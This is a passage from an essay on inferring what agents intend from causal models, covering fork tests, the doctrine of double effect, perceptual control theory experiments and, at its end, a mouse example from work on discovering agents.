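We can find this out by removing the damage. Somebody who smoked in order to harm their lungs would have no reason to smoke harmless cigarettes, but this smoker continues, because 5 is still more than 0. Removing the damage doesn't show whether the smoker minds it, however. They smoke with or without it, but doubling it would show that they aren't indifferent. Compagno and Zennaro's simulation only removes the damage, so it can't distinguish a smoker who tolerates the harm from one who doesn't care about it.

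Removing an unwanted side effect can also change behaviour. Somebody who gives the damage a weight of 6 doesn't smoke, but might start if cigarettes became harmless. An agent has less reason to act if the action stops making a difference to its intended effect, and more reason, or at least no less, if it stops making a difference to an unwanted side effect. This holds whether the experimenter blocks the effect or produces it by other means. For example, a miner whose lungs were already beyond saving might well decide that smoking could do them no further harm.

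Compagno and Zennaro don't build this distinction into their definition, which includes only the variable that the agent responds to. Among other uses, they propose intention discovery for finding out which effects of a medical treatment patients dislike so much that they don't complete it. Nobody takes the treatment to get those effects. One could say that the patients aim to avoid side effects, but that is their goal in stopping the treatment, not in taking it.

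### Actions that don't do what the agent thinks

The fork test also assumes that the agent is right about what the action does. In Compagno's example, a man performs magic rites for his health. The rites have no effect on his health, so the true graph has no arrow from the rites to his health. They do have other effects, such as taking up his afternoon. An investigator who tested each real effect would find that none of them mattered to him, and would never think to test whether his health did.

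Compagno's conclusion that this man's intention would not be observable seems too strong. If the man performs the rites only when he is ill, they will correlate with his illnesses, and he will stop when a doctor cures him. An investigator could discover this by curing him, even though the rites have no real effect to block. The data would contain clear evidence of what he was trying to do, but the formalism can't represent the result, because an intentional intervention requires the agent to respond to a real effect of the action.

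"Light" cigarettes are a more common example. Their filters have ventilation holes, so a testing machine draws in diluted smoke and records little tar. Smokers often cover the holes with their fingers or inhale more deeply, and the evidence suggests that light cigarettes offer no significant health benefit. In *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, Wilson, Weerasekera and colleagues (2009) surveyed smokers in New Zealand and found that 42% of those who smoked light brands believed light cigarettes were less harmful, compared with 26% of those who smoked regular brands.

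Suppose some of these people chose light cigarettes to protect their lungs. Less lung damage would then be the purpose of their choice, but not one of its effects. An investigator could test this by telling them that light cigarettes don't reduce lung damage and seeing whether they went back to regular ones. The survey alone doesn't show why they chose light cigarettes, since people might pick a brand for its taste and only later come to believe it is safer.

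Mistaken beliefs can also link two effects that the experimenter meant to change separately. According to Donny and White, more than 47% of smokers in a national American sample thought smoking low-nicotine cigarettes for 30 years carried a lower risk of cancer than smoking their usual brand for as long. In fact, burning tobacco causes most of the harm. An experimenter who announced a cut in nicotine would therefore change only one branch of the true graph, but many smokers would think both had changed. In the trials, this error probably worked against the main result, because people who think a cigarette is safer have less reason to cut down.

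## Why athletes train: effects that cannot be changed one at a time

Smoking causes pleasure and lung damage along separate branches, so an experimenter can in principle change one and leave the other alone. But the effects of an action often cause one another, and removing one then removes others with it. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno works through an example in which sport has four effects:

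sport → lose weight → be fit → live longer

sport → win medals

Suppose an investigator thinks that people play sport in order to be fit. Compagno describes three kinds of "confounding effect" that could make this hypothesis look right when it is wrong:

- Further effects come after the supposed goal in the chain. People may want to be fit only because it will help them live longer.
- Mediating effects come between the action and the supposed goal. People may only want to lose weight.
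- Parallel effects lie on another branch. People may be training for medals.

In the earlier *Final models*, Compagno divided such mistakes into those about the depth of an intention and those about its breadth. A man who goes to the cinema and meets somebody he hasn't seen for years may only have wanted to watch the film. Somebody who opens a window lets in both fresh air and cold, but probably wanted only the air.

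### Banning competitions, shortening lives and preventing fitness

To find out what people train for, Compagno proposes a fork test, in which he calls changing one of the effects "interference". He imagines banning athletes from competitions, forcing them to smoke so that sport no longer lengthens their lives, and putting them on a diet without protein, so that they still lose weight but don't get fit. If each athlete has one goal, and trains only if training makes a difference to it, the results should be as follows:

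| Athlete's goal | Competitions banned | Gain in lifespan cancelled | Fitness prevented, weight loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose weight | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Be fit | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Live longer | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Win medals | Stops | Continues | Continues |

Each goal has a different row, so the three results together identify the goal. Preventing fitness isn't enough by itself, because it also prevents the longer life that fitness would bring. Compagno writes that if people then train less, "we have proof that our hypothesis was correct", but this is true only if the investigator has already ruled out longer life as the goal.

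The evidence that athletes train to lose weight is the weakest, because it consists only of athletes who keep training in all three experiments, and someone who trains to see friends would do the same. Compagno warns against interfering with a mediating effect, since that removes everything after it in the chain. But once the other results are known, preventing weight loss would be useful, because it would stop people who train to lose weight but not those who train to see friends.

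Compagno also gives a one-line table of data for each interference. The lines for the competition ban and for smoking match his argument. The line for the diet describes an athlete who keeps training and losing weight without getting fit, which shouldn't happen if fitness is the goal. But Compagno codes the no-protein diet as 0, as if nobody had imposed it, when it should be 1. A single line can't settle the question anyway, since a few people may train for unusual reasons. In the text, Compagno calls for comparing how often people train with and without the interference.

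Such a comparison can also work when athletes have different goals. Suppose an investigator applies each interference to a separate random group, and the number of people training falls by 20% under the ban, 10% under smoking and 50% under the diet. If each athlete has only one goal, 20% train for medals and 10% for a longer life. The diet stops both those who train for a longer life and those who train to be fit, so 40% train to be fit. The remaining 30% want to lose weight or have a reason that isn't in the graph.

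### When an interference changes too much or too little

The table assumes that each interference does exactly what the investigator wants, but forced smoking would probably lower the effect without blocking it. In Compagno's model, a person either lives longer or doesn't, and smokers don't. But suppose smoking takes ten years off a person's life and training adds three. A smoker who trains still lives three years longer than a smoker who doesn't, so somebody who trains for a longer life has as much reason to train as before.

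Smoking also makes people less fit, so somebody who trains for fitness might stop training when made to smoke. They would stop on the diet too, and stopping in both cases is the pattern the table shows for somebody who wants to live longer. People on the diet may also stop training because the lack of protein makes them weak. An investigator could check whether they gave up other tiring activities, such as cycling to work.

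Observational data can sometimes replace these experiments, if the investigator controls for common causes. To test whether people train for medals, the investigator would compare people who enter competitions with people who don't. Compagno's example of a common cause is age, which may affect both training and medals. Suppose 80% of young people and 30% of older people train, whether or not they can compete. If three quarters of the people who compete are young, but only one quarter of the others are, then 67.5% of the people who compete will train, compared with 42.5% of the others. Competitions will seem to motivate people to train, although nobody trains for medals. Comparing people of the same age removes the difference.

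Controlling for age doesn't correct for people choosing whether to compete. Those who don't compete may never have cared about medals, so their training is weak evidence about everybody else. A season in which the organisers cancelled all competitions would be better evidence, unless whatever made them cancel also closed the gyms.

### Two reasons, either of which is enough

Suppose an athlete would train for fitness alone and would also train for medals alone. Banning competitions doesn't stop her, because she still wants to be fit. Preventing fitness doesn't stop her either, provided she can still win. An investigator who tried one interference at a time would conclude that she cared about neither:

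| Athlete | Fitness prevented | Competitions banned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains for fitness or medals, either being enough | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Trains for fitness and medals, needing both | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Cares about neither | Continues | Continues | Continues |

This is a difficulty for Compagno's definition of an intended effect as well as for his experiments. In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno rejects Davidson's view that an agent has exactly one primary reason for an action, and holds that several effects can be intended together. But if this athlete stopped wanting either fitness or medals, she would still train for the other, so by his counterfactual definition she intends neither.

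Compagno and Zennaro allow for agents with more than one aim, although their operator can't yet represent them. They mention testing all combinations of effects but admit that this doesn't scale. Four effects have 15 combinations to block, and 20 effects have more than a million. A chain of effects reduces the number. Preventing the athlete's weight loss also prevents fitness and longer life, so only seven of the 15 combinations differ in which effects they prevent.

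Making the action harder may avoid most of this work. Suppose the athlete values fitness at 3 and medals at 3, and the effort of training counts 2 against it. Either reason alone is enough to make her train. If the experimenter moves the gym further away, so that the effort counts 5, she still trains, since the two reasons together are worth 6, but blocking either one now stops her. The experimenter can then test the effects one at a time, as long as the values of the reasons simply add up and the effort is just below the level at which she would give up even with both reasons in place.

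Ordinary variation can also help show why an athlete trains. One reason hides the other only while both are available, so if an injury rules out medals for a season, preventing fitness in that season will stop her from training.

### Means, ends and two bombers

In Compagno's graph, an athlete who wants to be fit also needs to lose weight. If an experimenter prevents the weight loss, the athlete doesn't get fit, so she stops training. The fork test would therefore pick out weight loss as well as fitness, even if she doesn't care what she weighs.

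To find out whether the athlete wants to lose weight for its own sake, the experimenter has to break the link between weight loss and fitness. She stops training on the no-protein diet, where she loses weight without getting fit, but she would continue if training made her fit without changing her weight. Somebody who wanted only to lose weight would do the opposite in both cases. If an athlete has a single goal, it is the last effect in the chain whose removal stops the action.

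Whether a means counts as intended depends partly on how we define intention. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* defines an intended effect as either the agent's end or something the agent believes is part of the causal sequence leading to that end. On this definition, an athlete who trains to be fit also intends to lose weight, but doesn't intend to live longer or win medals. The investigator first has to find the end by experiment and can then identify the means from the graph, if the agent has the same graph in mind.

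Moral philosophers care about this definition because of the doctrine of double effect, on which it is harder to justify causing harm as a means than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, compares two bombers who each expect to kill ten thousand civilians. The terror bomber kills them to lower enemy morale. The tactical bomber (or "strategic bomber", in most later writing) wants to destroy a factory and knows that the civilians nearby will die. As graphs, one raid is a chain and the other is a fork:

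terror raid → civilian deaths → lower morale

civilian deaths ← tactical raid → factory destroyed

Bennett, who gave these lectures in 1980, looks for a question that the two men would answer differently. He asks whether each would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else each man is to imagine:

| What changes in the bomber's beliefs | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber | Equivalent in a causal model |
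|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deaths | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Set deaths to zero, but keep morale low |
| The deaths, their results and whatever must have come before them | Calls it off | Calls it off | Observe that there are no deaths |
| The deaths and their results | Calls it off | Goes ahead | do(deaths = 0) |

When the tactical bomber changes all the beliefs connected with the deaths, he treats "nobody died" as an observation and infers that the bombs must have missed, so the factory is still standing. To distinguish him from the terror bomber, we have to change only what is downstream of the deaths, as Pearl's do-operator does. Evacuating the town would be a real experiment of the same kind, because the tactical bomber would still fly but the terror bomber would have no reason to.

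Bennett accepts that this question correctly identifies what the bombers intend, but he can't see why the difference should matter morally. Both men would rather cause the deaths than call off the raid. Di Nucci raises a further doubt. If the two men believe the same things about how to win the war, the terror bomber's choice to kill children needs explaining. If they don't, the tactical bomber might have done the same had he shared the terror bomber's beliefs. An evacuation wouldn't reveal this, because it shows what an agent responds to given his present beliefs, not what he would be willing to do if he believed something else.

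### How finely to divide an effect

Bennett then argues that, by the same test, even the terror bomber doesn't intend to kill. To lower morale, the bomber only needs people to believe until the end of the war that the civilians are dead. Their bodies have to be "inoperative" for that long, but his plan would still work if they all got up again afterwards. He knows that they won't, but he would have gone ahead even if he had believed that they would.

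Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because the deaths seem too close to what the bomber intends to count as a mere side effect. In a causal graph, the problem is how to choose the variables. With a single variable for the deaths, blocking it stops the raid. If the modeller divides it in two, the graph becomes a fork:

lower morale ← belief that they are dead ← bodies inoperative during the war → bodies inoperative afterwards

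Blocking the right-hand branch doesn't stop the raid, so permanent death counts as a side effect. "Being fit" could likewise be divided into looking fit and having a strong heart, and if the athlete wants only one of them, the other is a side effect.

Sometimes the finer division is clearly right. Bennett describes a politician who breaks up a trade union so that it can't call a strike in December. He knows the union will never recover, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to recover in January. It seems natural to say he didn't intend to destroy it for good. Bennett finds no principle that allows this description of the politician but forbids the parallel one of the bomber.

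One reply, from Philippa Foot, is that an intention might include whatever is "too close" to what the agent intends, but Bennett objects that nobody has explained what closeness is or why it matters. Gilbert Harman replied that most people never distinguish being temporarily inoperative from being dead, so they can't intend the first without the second. This probably covers most real bombers, but not one who has thought about the distinction. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* calls such a person the "sophisticated" terror bomber.

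The most direct reply is that he makes the civilians appear dead *by killing them*. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, argues that killing is the agent's means of producing a convincing scene, and *Bennett, intention and the DDE* (2017) attributes the supposed refutations of this reply to a mistaken test question. On this view, the route the agent actually takes is what matters, even if he would have accepted another. An interference can't settle this, because it shows only what the agent would do if the route changed.

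The reply conflicts with what followers of Aquinas want to say about self-defence. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to use a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that the defender intends to stop the attacker and merely foresees the death. But if the bomber intends to kill people as a means of making them appear dead, the defender seems to intend to kill the attacker as a means of making the attacker harmless.

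An investigator who only wants to predict behaviour can often avoid the problem. If nothing can separate two effects, every possible experiment will have the same result whichever one the agent wants, so one variable can represent both. Nobody can bring the civilians back to life, so splitting their deaths into two variables would never improve a prediction. But somebody could rebuild the union, so a model of the politician should use separate variables for the union's two periods. This is a good rule for choosing variables, but it doesn't answer the moral question of what the bomber intends.

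### Giving a party because friends will clean up

Frances Kamm's party case is harder for the fork test because it involves an effect that is necessary for the action but isn't its purpose. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) describes the case, which comes from Kamm's book *Intricate Ethics*. A host wants to give a party to have fun, but it will make a big mess, and the host won't give the party if that means cleaning up alone. The guests, however, will feel indebted and help clean up. So the host gives the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted.

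party → fun

party → indebtedness → help → mess left over ← party

If an experimenter prevents the indebtedness, the host cancels the party, so the fork test wrongly identifies the indebtedness as an aim. Kamm concludes that an agent can depend on an effect in this way without intending it. As she puts it, having fun is the primary reason for the party, and the indebtedness only removes something that would have defeated that reason.

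Blocking effects one at a time can't distinguish Kamm's host from one who wants both fun and indebted friends and wouldn't give a party for either alone. Supplying the indebtedness can. Liao mentions somebody who gives a party so that the guests will vote for them in a country club election, which provides another comparison. Suppose that neither of the other two hosts minds the mess:

| Change | Kamm's host | Host who wants votes | Host who needs both fun and votes |
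|---|---|---|---|
| The party would be dull | Cancels | Goes ahead | Cancels |
| The guests wouldn't feel indebted | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| The guests already feel indebted enough | Goes ahead | Cancels | Cancels |
| The guests wouldn't feel indebted, but a cleaner will come | Goes ahead | Cancels | Cancels |

An agent loses a reason to act when somebody else supplies an effect the agent is aiming at, but not when somebody else supplies a mere condition for acting. If the guests already owe Kamm's host a favour, they will help clean up, and the host can still throw the party for fun. But a host who wanted them to owe a favour in order to win their votes would no longer need the party. Means behave like aims in this respect, since the terror bomber would stay at home if another air force had already killed the civilians and broken the enemy's morale.

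Kamm uses the party to defend a verdict about a runaway trolley heading towards five people. Someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will hit one person and stop. The side track loops back, so if that person weren't there, the trolley would kill the five from the other side. Kamm holds that someone may turn the trolley because it will hit the person on the side track, without intending to hit him. She treats the goal as saving the five from the trolley in front of them, and its return around the loop as a new problem, like the mess from the party. Liao finds this implausible, since a trolley from behind is just as deadly. If the goal is simply to save the five, hitting the one person is a step towards it and therefore a means.

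Kamm replaces the counterfactual test with three signs of intention adapted from Michael Bratman. People who intend an effect look for ways to bring it about, try another way if the first fails, and avoid plans that conflict with it. Bennett mentions similar evidence about his bombers. If a civilian survives, the terror bomber has a reason to drop another bomb, whereas the tactical bomber may be glad.

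A second attempt is good evidence of an aim, but some people who intend an effect never try again. In Liao's counterexample, a mortal enemy asks a guest at a party to pass the nuts. The guest notices that the enemy is fatally allergic to them, and passes them. The guest hadn't been looking for a way to kill the enemy and wouldn't try again if the enemy left the nuts alone, but clearly intends the enemy's death. Blocking the death wouldn't reveal the intention either, because if the nuts had been harmless, the guest would have passed them out of politeness.

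## Moving one object on purpose: finding a goal from natural disturbances

The weather helped reveal what the person at the heater wanted because it changed the temperature but not the bill. If every effect of an action has its own source of variation, ordinary records may be enough to identify the intended one, without anybody blocking or supplying anything. The psychologist Richard Marken built an online game, *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, that works this way. Three characters move around a screen while a stream of doughnuts comes towards them. The player chooses one character and steers it with the mouse, either to dodge the doughnuts or to bite them. But the mouse moves all three characters at once, so a spectator can't tell which one the player is steering.

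A computer program can identify which character the player is moving on purpose. It applies a different, continually changing push to each character, and the player has to cancel the push on the chosen character to keep it on course. The same hand movements don't cancel the pushes on the other two. The program therefore correlates each character's movements with the push on it and picks the character with the lowest correlation. It also detects when the player switches to another character.

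### One hand and three objects

Let M be the movement of the mouse, O1, O2 and O3 the positions of the characters, and D1, D2 and D3 the pushes, which control engineers call disturbances. The graph has three parts:

M → O1 ← D1

M → O2 ← D2

M → O3 ← D3

The mouse movement M is a fork because it affects three positions, and each position is a collider between M and a disturbance. If nobody were responding to the screen, M would be independent of all three disturbances.

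Suppose each position is the sum of its two causes, so O1 = M + D1, and the disturbances are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A player who holds the first character still at 0 must make M equal to −D1. The second character is then at D2 − D1, which has a variance of 2. Its covariance with D2 is 1, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

| Character | Position | Variance | Correlation with its own disturbance | Correlation between its disturbance and the mouse |
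|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (held still) | 0 | 0 | None, as it doesn't move | −1 |
| Second | D2 − D1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Third | D3 − D1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0 |

The last column gives the results of three collider tests. Without an agent, the mouse and D1 should be independent, so their correlation of −1 suggests an agent. The mouse is independent of D2 and D3, which suggests that the agent is not responding to the other two characters. We can therefore use the same records to detect an agent and infer its intention. Unlike the fork test of Compagno and Zennaro, this method doesn't need an experimenter to set any of the effects.

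In the game, a computer generates the disturbances, but natural ones would also work. Suppose one boiler heats a kitchen, a study and a bedroom. An oven also warms the kitchen, the sun warms the study, and an open window cools the bedroom. If somebody turns the boiler down whenever the oven is on, regardless of the sun and the window, they are probably trying to keep the kitchen comfortable.

The investigator has to measure the disturbances and know which effect each one changes. The disturbances also have to vary separately. If D1 and D2 correlated at 0.9, the mouse would correlate with D2 at −0.9, even though the player was responding only to the first character. The second character's variance would fall to 0.2 and its correlation with D2 to 0.22, so it would look almost as well controlled as the first. The investigator also has to measure the intended effect. Otherwise, somebody who turns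 the boiler down to protect a cake cooling in the kitchen would seem to want a comfortable kitchen.

### Following a change of mind

A player who dodges doughnuts moves a character rather than holding it still, so variation in its position can be intended. Suppose the player moves the first character along a path with a variance of 1, independently of the disturbances. Its position is still uncorrelated with D1, while the positions of the other two characters each have a correlation of 0.58 with their own disturbances.

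In an experiment from 1983, reprinted in Marken's *More Mind Readings* (2001), people used one joystick to move a square and a diamond, each with its own disturbance. They moved one symbol back and forth as they liked and switched to the other whenever a tone sounded. Marken used a measure called the stability factor, which is the variance that the square would have if the joystick and the disturbance were independent, divided by the variance it actually has. A value well above 1 means that the joystick is cancelling the disturbance to the square. Just before each tone, the values were as follows:

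| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1.43 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Second person | 1.86 | 1.14 | 2.01 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 0.73 | 1.62 |
| Person not looking at the screen | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.26 |

For both people who could see the screen, the factor alternated between high and low. This regular alternation is the main evidence, because Marken inferred from the factor itself which symbol they had started with. He set the threshold at 1.2, which he calculated the factor would exceed by chance 5% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because the disturbances changed slowly and successive measurements were therefore not independent. For the person who wasn't looking, the factor exceeded the threshold in one of seven periods.

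Even the high values are modest, because people were moving the square as well as steadying it. If control is perfect and the disturbance has variance 1, the factor is 1 + 2/s², where s² is the variance of the intended movement. So a factor of 1.43 could come from a player with perfect control whose intended movements had nearly five times the variance of the disturbance.

Correlation avoids this problem but can miss an object that is imperfectly controlled. If a player tries to hold the first character still but cancels only 90% of each push, the character moves by just a tenth of D1, yet its correlation with D1 is still 1. A program that picked the character with the lowest correlation would pick one of the others, at 0.74. The stability factor would correctly identify the first character, because its variance is only 1/181 of what would be expected without control. An investigator who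 doesn't know whether the agent wants the object to stay still should use both measures.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Both measures are ways of carrying out the test for the controlled variable, proposed by William Powers. Powers founded perceptual control theory, on which behaviour consists of keeping one's perceptions at the values one wants. As Marken describes it, the test goes like this:

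1. Guess which variable the agent is controlling.
2. Find a disturbance that would change this variable if nobody were controlling it, and work out by how much.
3. Apply the disturbance, or wait for it to occur, and measure the variable.
4. If the variable changes as much as expected, reject the guess and try another.
5. If it changes much less than expected, check that the agent's actions are what cancelled the disturbance.

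The last step excludes things that simply don't move. A heavy rock also stays where it is when somebody pushes it, but not because anybody is holding it in place.

In the fork test, an experimenter fixes an effect and watches whether the action changes, whereas in Powers's test, the experimenter nudges an effect and watches whether the agent restores it. Nudging doesn't require overpowering the agent, an advantage that Kennaway (2013) points out in *When causation does not imply correlation*. To fix a variable that somebody is controlling, an experimenter has to overpower them, and people who have lost control may not behave normally. If the experimenter pushes too weakly to overpower them, the supposed intervention is only another disturbance.

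Powers's coin game shows how much depends on the first step. One player arranges four coins to satisfy a secret condition, and the other changes the arrangement to find out what the condition is. The first player corrects any change that breaks the condition and otherwise says "no error". If the condition is that two coins show heads and two show tails, the first player won't correct the second for moving coins without flipping them, so a second player who thinks only of shapes will be puzzled. The second player wins after correctly predicting three corrections and three "no error" responses.

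The second player can meet this standard with the wrong answer. Suppose the first player wants an *even number* of heads, and the second player guesses two heads and two tails. Turning over a single coin breaks both conditions, and sliding a coin across the table breaks neither, so the second player could get all six predictions right. Turning over both heads would expose the mistake, because four tails satisfy the real condition but not the guessed one.

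Research on baseball has run into the same difficulty. One hypothesis was that fielders run so as to control the acceleration of the ball's image across the eye. In 1995, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser put video cameras on fielders' shoulders and found that this acceleration varied widely between balls hit along different paths, so the fielders weren't controlling it. But the image kept to a straight line, and in a 1997 paper Marken accepted the straight line as the controlled variable. In another paper in the same collection, he reports that a model of a fielder fits best if it controls the *velocity* of the image. If fielders do control velocity, the straight line was a stable side effect. The test is better at ruling out wrong candidates than at showing that the remaining one is right.

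### Three cars behind a red one

Sometimes the records contain no useful disturbance. In Marken's *Detection of Intention* (2012), three cars move around a screen behind a red car. Only one of them is following it, while the other two take the same route by coincidence. As long as the red car keeps to its route, an observer can't tell which car is following it. When the user steers the red car off its route with the mouse, only the following car changes course.

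Drivers in films do the same when they suspect somebody is tailing them. They make several turns and see whether the car behind is still there. This distinguishes following from coincidence, but a trailer would also make every turn. The fifth step of Powers's test would exclude the trailer, because a tow bar pulls it along and it does nothing itself to stay behind.

### Strong causes that leave no correlation

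Good control can remove the correlation between an action and its intended effect. In the game, the mouse has a correlation of 0.71 with the positions of the second and third characters, which it moves only as a side effect, but no correlation with the position of the first character, because the player holds that one still. An investigator who tried to identify the player's goal by looking for the effect most strongly correlated with the action would choose a side effect every time.

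Kennaway shows that this happens in control systems generally. His simplest example has a perception P, which the system tries to keep at a target R, an output O, and a disturbance D:

P = O + D

rate of change of O = k(R − P)

If P is below the target, the output rises until the gap closes. Kennaway set R to 0 and k to 100 and ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds. The disturbance changed over about one second, a hundred times slower than the system's response. He treats correlations weaker than about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero.

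| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and perception | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and perception | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the perception | −0.999 |

The correlation between output and perception is zero because, with R at 0, P is proportional to the rate at which O changes. A variable that ends where it started has zero correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes through each value as often on the way up as on the way down.

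This violates faithfulness, the assumption that variables connected in the graph are dependent in the data. The earlier violations, such as the agent who heats a room that would be either cold or hot, depended on exact probabilities, but Kennaway's remains if the controller's strength changes slightly or more data is collected. His system does contain a loop, so it lies outside the theory of loop-free graphs in which faithfulness is usually defined. Kennaway accepts this, but argues that attempts to extend the theory to systems with loops also exclude control systems.

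The variables are still dependent despite the zero correlations. Anyone who knew D exactly could recover the link between O and P, because P is the sum of O and D. But investigators seldom know every disturbance. When Kennaway left a tenth of the variance of D unmeasured, the sum of O and the measured part of D had a correlation of only 0.13 with P.

A correlation of −0.999 between the disturbance and the output mostly helps the collider test. Both are causes of the perception and should be independent without an agent, so a correlation this strong very clearly violates that independence. An agent is therefore easier to detect when it controls the perception better.

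Learning the causal graph from the same records can hide the evidence of an agent. An algorithm that assumed faithfulness would remove both arrows into the perception and connect the disturbance directly to the output, so the graph would no longer contain the collider. For example, if a heater is on exactly when the weather is bad, the room is always warm. Somebody who knew nothing about heaters might conclude that neither the heater nor the weather affects the temperature. The investigator therefore has to learn the graph from physics, experiments, or a period without an agent.

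The disturbance also has to be slow enough for the agent to resist. When Kennaway made the signals change ten times faster than the controllers could respond, the output in two of his examples no longer correlated with anything. Compagno and Zennaro rule out such cases by assuming that the agent acts faster than outside conditions change.

Even a successful test may identify only a variable closely related to the controlled one. In another of Kennaway's examples, somebody puts a candle next to a thermostat. The furnace then runs less and the rest of the room gets colder, because the thermostat controls the temperature at its own sensor, which usually but not always matches the temperature of the room. Somebody who noticed only that the candle reduced the furnace's output might look for a candle detector that doesn't exist.

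### What the agent needs to know

Kennaway's controller responds only to the gap between its perception and its target, so it doesn't need to sense the disturbance or have a model of its surroundings. The agent in a structural final model needs more information, because it responds to the value that the perception would have had without the agent. Here, that value is D if the output would otherwise be 0. The rule O = −D gives almost the same records as Kennaway's controller and avoids the loop, but it assumes the agent has information that a simple feedback system doesn't have.

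People can also cancel a disturbance without seeing it. In Marken's *Stimulus-Response vs. Control* (2014), a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor under a target for a minute while an invisible disturbance pushes the cursor. The disturbance repeats exactly after 30 seconds. The hand movements in the two halves typically correlate at about 0.99, but the cursor movements, which are all the person can see of the disturbance, typically correlate at close to zero and seldom above 0.3.

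To test whether people simply remember their movements from the first half, Marken suggests closing one's eyes when the disturbance repeats and trying to make the same movements again. He predicts that the correlation between the two sets of hand movements will be quite low and the cursor will drift away from the target.

### Observers who mistake a side effect for the goal

Because good control keeps the intended effect still, the most noticeable results of an action can be side effects. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) tested whether this misleads observers in *Control blindness*. They filmed two people using pens to pull on opposite ends of a pair of knotted rubber bands while the pens drew on a whiteboard. The volunteer on the left had to keep the knot over a dot while the demonstrator on the right moved the other pen. To do this, the volunteer had to make roughly equal and opposite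 movements, which drew a shape a bit like two kangaroos boxing.

Viewers watched the 32-second film and said what they thought the volunteer had been told to do. The first study asked just over a hundred visitors to university open days, and none gave the right answer. Many thought the volunteer was drawing something, copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. In an online study of 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before, 13% gave the right answer and 84% mistook a side effect for the goal. When told the right answer, 68% rated it as very believable, so most could recognise the goal even though they hadn't thought of it.

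In the third study, Willett and colleagues asked 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the volunteer's pen. Five of the first group and four of the second gave the right answer. The researchers conclude that inattention is unlikely to explain the mistake, but the people assigned to the knot didn't watch it very closely. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the time they spent looking at the knot at 4.8 on average and at the pen at 4.3. The study shows that a mild instruction doesn't help much, but not whether people who concentrated on the knot would do better.

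It also seems harsh to count "do the opposite of the person on the right" as the same kind of mistake as "draw a kangaroo". If the two rubber bands are equally stretchy, the knot stays over the dot only when the pens mirror each other. A volunteer told to mirror the demonstrator's pen would produce almost the same film, so the viewers could not rule out this goal.

The researchers' computer model doesn't exclude it either. The model moves its pen only to keep the knot in place, and its movements had a correlation of 0.98 with the volunteer's. But a model that just reversed the demonstrator's movements would probably fit about as well, for the same reason. We know the volunteer's goal from the instruction they received.

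Changing the rubber bands could show which of the two goals the volunteer has. In *More Mind Readings*, Marken describes replacing the volunteer's band with a thicker one. A volunteer who is controlling the knot then moves less for each pull by the demonstrator, because a smaller movement balances it. A volunteer who is mirroring the demonstrator's hand would move as far as before, so the knot would drift away from the dot. Marken uses the example to argue that such responses depend on the bands rather than on how sensitive the volunteer is, but it also works as a fork test.

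A follow-up study used live participants instead of a film. In *Observers fail to detect that behavior is the control of perception*, Mansell, Curtis and Zink (2019) tested 164 people in pairs. One member of each pair, the actor, used a mouse to keep a dot inside a circle. The disturbance to the dot traced the word "hello" upside down, so the hand movements that cancelled it wrote "hello" the right way up on the screen. Most observers thought the actor had been told to write the word. The actors described their task as keeping the dot inside the circle and didn't know they had written a word.

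*Theories underpinning psychological practice 'wrong'* (Addelman, 2019) reports that Mansell takes the study to support a wider criticism of psychology, including of programmes that try to stop people smoking by removing the cues that trigger it. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that observers can misjudge a goal when the goal is to keep a dot still in a circle and the side effect is a word. It didn't measure how often such mistakes happen elsewhere or test whether any particular programme works.

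The observers' mistake was also reasonable. Hand movements hardly ever spell a word by accident, so somebody almost certainly intended the "hello". The observers attributed that intention to the actor, but it belonged to the experimenters, who had put the word into the disturbance. If the observers had watched the same actor with a different disturbance, they would have seen the writing change while the dot stayed in the circle.

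## A mouse after cheese and a garage burned for insurance: tests that change what an action leads to

If somebody reversed the controls of a computer game, the players would soon start moving their hands the other way. But a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe became wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy, or rule for acting, if their actions influenced the world differently.

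Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The graph is a chain:

choice → position → finding the cheese

With these numbers, the mouse does better by going right. Changing p or q can reverse this:

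| Chance of ending up on the chosen side (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Finds cheese if it goes right | Finds cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% |

The collider test would miss this mouse. Whether the mouse finds the cheese depends on both its choice and the cheese's location, but it has to choose before it knows the location. It goes right every time, so its choice can't correlate with anything. The records would be the same for a clockwork mouse that always turned right.

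### Mechanisms and terminal arrows

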